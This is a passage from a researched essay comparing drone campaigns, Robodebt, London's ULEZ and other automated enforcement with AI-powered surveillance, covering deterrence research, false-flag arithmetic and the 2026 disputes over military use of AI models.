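Of these responses, institutional challenge has the best record, but only where the institution could bind whoever ran the system. An Australian court could declare a debt raised under Robodebt unlawful and expect the government to obey. The Pakistani judges who ruled against American drone strikes had no such power over the CIA. Iranian women can't expect a court to strike down the dress code, so open refusal was essentially the only way left for them to live as they wanted. Robodebt was also chosen as an example because the challenge succeeded, and many lawsuits fail, as the London councils' did.

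Hidden evasion changes policy least, because an authority that doesn't know about it has no reason to respond. It may still be the sensible choice for someone who only wants to avoid a fine.

Sabotage can coincide with a concession, as it did in France. During the yellow vest protests of 2018 and 2019, people damaged about 60 per cent of the country's speed cameras, far more than in London. The government later let local authorities restore a higher speed limit on some roads. But hundreds of thousands of people had also demonstrated, and the demonstrations probably worried ministers more than the damage to the cameras.

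### Popular rules and appeals

One argument, supported by some research, is that people will accept automated enforcement if they support the rule and can get errors corrected. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler asked 1,575 people in Chicago whether they obeyed everyday laws, such as those on speeding and parking. Those who thought the authorities were legitimate were more likely to say they did, and their view of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the police and courts treated people fairly. The study relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, and human officers enforced the laws.

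Iran fits the argument well because so many women reject the rule itself, but London fits it only partly. Drivers there can contest a penalty, and those wrongly charged in Chingford could get their money back. However, YouGov's *What do Londoners think about ULEZ in 2026?* found that Londoners support the zone in the central congestion charge area but not across Greater London. About 97 per cent of vehicles comply anyway, but high compliance is poor evidence that people accept a rule. Most vehicles already complied, and many other owners found it cheaper to change their car than to pay every day.

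In the US, support for license plate readers depended on what the police used them for. Many councils had bought a system to catch car thieves and turned against it when they learned that immigration officers were benefiting from it. An appeals process would not have helped, because the councils objected to searches that worked as intended.

Robodebt is the hardest case for the argument. The government presented the scheme as a way to recover money from people who had claimed too much, and won an election in May 2019 while it was running. Most voters were not on benefits and would never receive a debt letter, so they had little reason to ask whether the debts were real. People who received the letters could appeal, but a successful appeal corrected only one debt. The government kept using the method for more than two and a half years after Carney explained what was wrong with it.

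## What carries over from armed drones to AI monitoring and enforcement

A missile strike and a wrongful debt letter affect people in almost entirely different ways. Anyone using the drone campaign in North Waziristan to understand AI monitoring has to ask which features the two share, and which of those made people behave as they did.

### Five cases side by side

Human crews did the watching and the killing in North Waziristan and Kherson. Software assisted officials in Iran and under Secure Communities, the US fingerprint-checking programme. In London, cameras do the detecting.

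| | North Waziristan | Kherson | Secure Communities | Iran's dress code | London's ULEZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst penalty | Death | Death | Deportation | Flogging or prison | £180 notice, more if unpaid |
| Detection | Near-constant watching, few strikes | Likely outdoors | Near certain after an arrest | Patchy | Likely on most journeys |
| Can people know the rule? | No | Yes: any movement | Partly: unclear who sees family data | Yes | Yes |
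| Errors | Disputed | Attacks on civilians are deliberate | Little known | Little known | Some, with refunds |
| Appeal | None | None | Immigration courts | Courts that enforce the rule | Yes |
| Leaving | Too costly for many | Most have left | Leaving is the penalty | Means emigrating | Change car or route |
| Watcher | Foreign state, with Pakistan's secret consent | Foreign enemy | Government of the country they live in | Own government | Elected mayor |
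| Main response | Avoid gatherings, suspect neighbours | Stay indoors, leave, defend the city | Citizens avoid benefits too | Open refusal | Compliance, some sabotage |

Five cases are too few for a statistical test of seven features, because almost any pattern would fit. Two comparisons are more useful because one feature differed while most others stayed the same. In Datta Khel, the strike on the jirga didn't change the penalty, the watcher or the lack of any appeal, but people stopped believing they knew the rule and began to fear gatherings of every kind. In American sanctuary cities, migrants still faced deportation if immigration officers found them, but local authorities had limited what they would pass on, and Hispanic citizens there hardly withdrew from benefits. The strike also left a district in mourning, and sanctuary cities differ from others in many ways, so neither comparison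 is perfect. Still, both suggest that how much lawful activity people give up depends mainly on whether they can tell what will expose them.

The severity of the punishment alone predicts this less well. Iranian women risked flogging and prison, which is worse than anything a US citizen risked by applying for food stamps. Yet many Iranian women kept visiting cafés and government offices while breaking the one rule they objected to, whereas the US citizens gave up food stamps even though applying was legal.

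Knowing the rule helps only people who can obey it. *The enduring problem of ‘grey’ drone violence* (Enemark, 2021) lists behaviour that US officials had publicly mentioned as grounds for a signature strike, including "transporting weapons" and "consorting with known militants". A farmer in North Waziristan who was too afraid to refuse the Taliban a room could have read that list and still been unable to comply. People in Kherson face the same problem because they cannot avoid moving around.

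Other features explain the other responses better. People left when the danger was grave and they had the means to go. They went to court or to a council when it could bind whoever ran the system, as in Australia and Evanston. In the American drone campaign, people had no such recourse before a strike. Enemark quotes Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, who argued in 2010 that a state acting in legitimate self-defence did not have to give its targets legal process before killing them. None of the seven features explains suspicion between neighbours, which seems to come from the belief that the watcher relies on informers.

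The error rate is the hardest feature to connect with behaviour because the people affected rarely learn it. In 2016 the US government reported that 473 strikes outside war zones over seven years had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. On those figures, non-combatants were 2.4 to 4.7 per cent of the dead. Residents had no reason to trust a count that depended on whom officials called a combatant, and they acted on their own estimates.

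### Certainty, severity and unclear rules

In *Deterrence*, a 2017 review of criminological research, Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, offenders face much harsher penalties once they turn 18, but a careful study found no clear drop in offending at that age. By contrast, when police in Minneapolis roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Tyler (2024), summarising the same field, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

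This does not necessarily conflict with Waziristan, where people gave up evenings with friends because of a small chance of death. Most of the research on severity compares long prison sentences with longer ones. Nagin thinks each extra year adds less deterrence than the one before, so a missile could still deter far more than a fine. The people in these studies also had something to gain from committing crimes. A man who stays home for the evening gives up much less than his life, so even a slight risk of death can be enough to keep him there.

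A harsh penalty may deter people only if the chance of receiving it is high enough to be credible, a hypothesis Paternoster and Iovanni discuss. If so, Iran's proposed ten-year sentences would have frightened fewer women once so many were going unveiled that each had little chance of arrest.

All these studies concern acts that people know to be crimes, such as robbery or carrying a gun. Nagin does not discuss rules that people have to guess, but it is possible to extend the reasoning. The risk a person sees in an act is roughly:

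perceived risk = chance that the rule covers the act × chance of detection

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that police software treats his late-night visits to a friend as suspicious. If human watchers would notice only one visit in a hundred, his risk per visit is:

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

That is 1 in 5,000, and he can forget about it. If software notices 99 per cent of visits, the risk becomes:

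0.02 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02

It is now about 1 in 50, although neither the law nor his opinion of it has changed. If he knows an act is allowed, the first number is zero, so better detection makes no difference. More certain detection should therefore make people follow a clear rule more closely, but when a rule is unclear, it should make them avoid more lawful activity.

However, people respond to the risk they perceive, and software is harder to notice than a police officer. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence stops people from offending, and less by catching offenders afterwards. After German forces arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which visible policing does less to deter, changed less. A camera looks the same after it gets new software, so the new software may deter nobody until arrests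 or warning texts make the camera's abilities known. People would then have to infer the rule being enforced from who was caught, much as Waziris inferred the rule for drone strikes from who was killed.

### The end of inattention

Until recently, most surveillance footage went unwatched. Axios' *AI is "awakening" surveillance cameras* (2019) describes a country with millions of cameras and far too few people to watch them, so anyone passing a camera could rightly expect to go unnoticed at the time. Even paid watchers miss things. According to the NZ Herald, the US Justice Department has called the work "boring and mesmerising" and said that attention fades after about 20 minutes.

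Armed forces were also short of people to watch their drone video. *Surveillance and violence from afar*, by the criminologists Tyler Wall and Torin Monahan (2011), cites figures showing that Predators and Reapers over Iraq and Afghanistan collected 16,000 hours of video a month. Watching all of it once would have taken 100 people working 160 hours each. Crews fired missiles in 244 of 10,499 missions in 2007 and 2008, or about one in 43, so nearly all of this effort went into surveillance. Because a single Reaper patrol needed 171 people, the United States could watch only a few places this closely.

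AI has removed much of this limit. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, a US campaign group, wrote in March 2025 that analysing an hour of video with a large commercial model seemed to cost about 10 cents. At that price, analysing the drones' monthly footage would cost $1,600. Monitoring a street camera continuously for a year (8,760 hours) would cost $876, compared with $175,200 for guards paid $20 an hour. A town that wouldn't pay guards to watch a quiet street might well pay $876 a year for AI to do it.

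Older software could recognise only the objects that its makers had trained it to find. The newer models accept instructions in ordinary language, so a shopkeeper or police officer can ask for an alert whenever someone is "behaving suspiciously". This makes them much easier to use, but it also lets every operator write a private rule, which may be too vague for anyone to obey. The models were also unreliable in early 2025. When the research firm IPVM tested one company's product, some results were very impressive and others very bad. Models have improved a great deal since, but even with a more accurate model, passers-by can't know what its operator means by "suspicious".

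AI can also search old footage. People who avoid attention today can't know what a future official will look for, or whether what they do now will be legal then. In the United States, for example, police searched stored number-plate records for a woman who had had an abortion.

Some police forces already have such tools. In July 2025, the ACLU reported that Flock, the number-plate camera company, was using AI to flag drivers' movements as suspicious and alert police. This resembles the reasoning behind a signature strike, though it leads to a police stop rather than a missile strike. *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance* (Stanley, 2025) describes how the company's cameras have gained other uses that towns did not buy them for. In September 2025, the ACLU reported that autonomous drone patrols were beginning to appear.

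AI monitoring will change enforcement most where penalties are also automatic. Stanley expects operators to enforce almost every rule that a camera can check. Legislators wrote many of those rules, such as those on jaywalking and littering, when they could assume that officers would overlook most offences.

### What developers and governments say they will allow

In a public dispute in early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models of Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law had not kept up with AI. Officials can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI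 can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale", and a promise to obey the law would not prevent this.

President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars. In August, a judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and struck down one of two designations. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted the argument that restricted models might shut down during a military operation.

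OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out. The contract allows "all lawful purposes". After criticism, the two sides added a clause barring intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies, which addresses Amodei's main example.

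The contract still leaves gaps. It covers one department, so it does not bind immigration officers or local police. It protects "U.S. persons and nationals", which excludes many of the migrants with the most reason to fear surveillance. Its wording on high-stakes decisions applies only where existing rules already require a human's approval. OpenAI says it can check compliance because its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that it controls. The public can't check any of this, and The Intercept (2026) told readers not to "expect any proof".

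A developer's refusal offers some protection, but a government can go to another company or run a freely available model itself. Rules that bind the government would offer more, and Congress has been slow to write them. Section 702, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, also gives them access to messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners. The law expired in June 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) urged Congress to use the lapse to close such loopholes before AI outpaced the law. According to Matthew Guariglia's *EFF to Congress* (2026), the programme was still some months from shutting down in November, though the law had lapsed, and its supporters were trying to renew it through a bill that Congress has to pass.

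A Senate committee approved draft rules for military AI in June. They would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals. The records could help an investigator establish why someone died, but unless officials release them, the person's neighbours will know no more about the reason than people in Datta Khel did.

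The European Union has gone further on paper. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act does not apply to national security, where governments have the strongest reasons to keep their criteria secret.

### Searching a large population for a few offenders

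Even a very accurate system will mostly flag innocent people if offenders are rare enough. Suppose a government monitors 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are offenders. Its software catches 99 per cent of the offenders and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 correct flags

9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999 false flags

Only 9 per cent of the 10,989 people flagged are offenders, so an officer who trusts every alert because the system is "99 per cent accurate" will be wrong about ten out of every eleven people flagged.

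The Israeli officers who described Lavender said that about 10 per cent of the people it marked were not militants. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.1 per cent in this example, which is the share of all innocent people that the system wrongly flags. Although 0.1 per cent sounds much better than 10, 91 per cent of the people flagged by the imaginary system are innocent.

Now suppose the government repeats the search every month, and that each month's errors are independent of the last. An innocent person's chance of at least one false flag within a year is:

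1 − 0.999¹² ≈ 0.0119

Across 9,999,000 innocent people, that comes to about 119,000. After ten years it would be about 1.1 million, or one in nine, and nearly everyone would know somebody who had been falsely flagged.

Real errors are seldom independent, because software that misreads a person's work pattern or circle of friends will probably do so again next month. In the extreme case, the same 9,999 people would receive all the false flags, twelve each in a year. The harm would fall much more heavily on far fewer people, and the majority would have little reason to care. Robodebt was closer to this pattern, because income averaging repeatedly produced false debts for people with irregular work.

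Human review can remove most of the errors if reviewers have enough time and look at separate evidence. If they correctly cleared 95 per cent of the innocent people flagged and mistakenly cleared 5 per cent of the offenders, about 940 offenders and 500 innocent people would remain, so nearly two-thirds of the flags would be right. Reviewing a month's flags at an hour per case would take about 70 full-time officers. At 20 seconds per case, the time one Israeli officer said he spent, one person could review them all in 61 hours but would leave most of the mistakes in place.

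A more accurate system would also help. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would produce about 100 false flags a month, and nine flags in ten would be right. Software can approach that accuracy more easily when it checks number plates against a list than when it judges whether someone intends to commit a crime, because a plate is either on the list or not.

The original system would still deter offenders, because an offender's chance of being flagged is 990 times an innocent person's. A government could truthfully report a fall in crime even though most of the people it questioned had done nothing wrong.

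### Objections to the comparison

War affects almost everything that researchers measured under drones. Nobody can say how much of the trauma in Yemen, the school closures in Waziristan or the exodus from Kherson would have happened without drones, so none of those figures is a sound basis for predicting life under AI monitoring. There is better evidence that monitoring makes people more cautious, because this also happens in places at peace. American citizens withdrew from benefits, and some Wikipedia readers avoided articles about terrorism. These peacetime studies show a milder form of caution where the stakes are lower, and the evidence from drones adds detail on how people reason when a mistake could kill them.

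Another objection is that machines may be more predictable than officials. A police officer can be tired, prejudiced or open to bribes, whereas London's cameras charge every vehicle by the same published standard. This is an advantage where a rule is simple and public, and it may be one reason most London drivers comply. But people may be unable to work out a rule even when it is applied consistently, and the rule may be wrong. Robodebt applied the same wrong formula to everyone. Software that scores people on hundreds of details may treat identical cases identically, but no two people are identical, so people learn little from what happened to their neighbours. Its operators can also change the threshold or replace the model without telling anyone.

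A government could use AI to make enforcement clearer by letting people ask beforehand whether an act would be flagged. Software could answer millions of these questions, while few police forces could spare enough officers to do so. But offenders could also ask, and adjust their behaviour until the answer was no. Such evasion is a much greater concern for terrorism than for parking, so governments are least likely to explain the decisions of systems that carry the heaviest penalties. None of the research described here directly compares how well people can predict a machine's decisions and an official's, so the objection may still be right for many everyday rules.

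Most drone studies describe attacks by a foreign power. Police officers, by contrast, live under the same laws as the people they watch, and usually have to give reasons to a court. Enemark argues that the US used drones in Pakistan to contain a threat from people for whose welfare it took no responsibility, and that this was neither war nor law enforcement. A government that depends on its citizens' votes and taxes has more reason to correct its mistakes, so one would expect its citizens to be less afraid and more of their complaints to succeed.

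Drone technology has moved from war abroad to policing at home more easily than the legal protections have. By 2010 the United States was flying six unarmed Predators along its border with Mexico, according to Wall and Monahan, and a senior police officer in Houston would not rule out using drones to write traffic tickets. A domestic government also has powers that a foreign one lacks, such as stopping a person's benefits or freezing his bank account, and he can't escape these measures by moving to the next district.

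People also differ in how much influence they have over the government that watches them. London's drivers could vote against their mayor, and American towns could cancel a camera contract. Migrants who risked deportation under Secure Communities had no vote, and depended on sympathetic cities and on relatives who were citizens. Although they lived under the government that watched them, they had little more influence over it than the people of North Waziristan had over the CIA.
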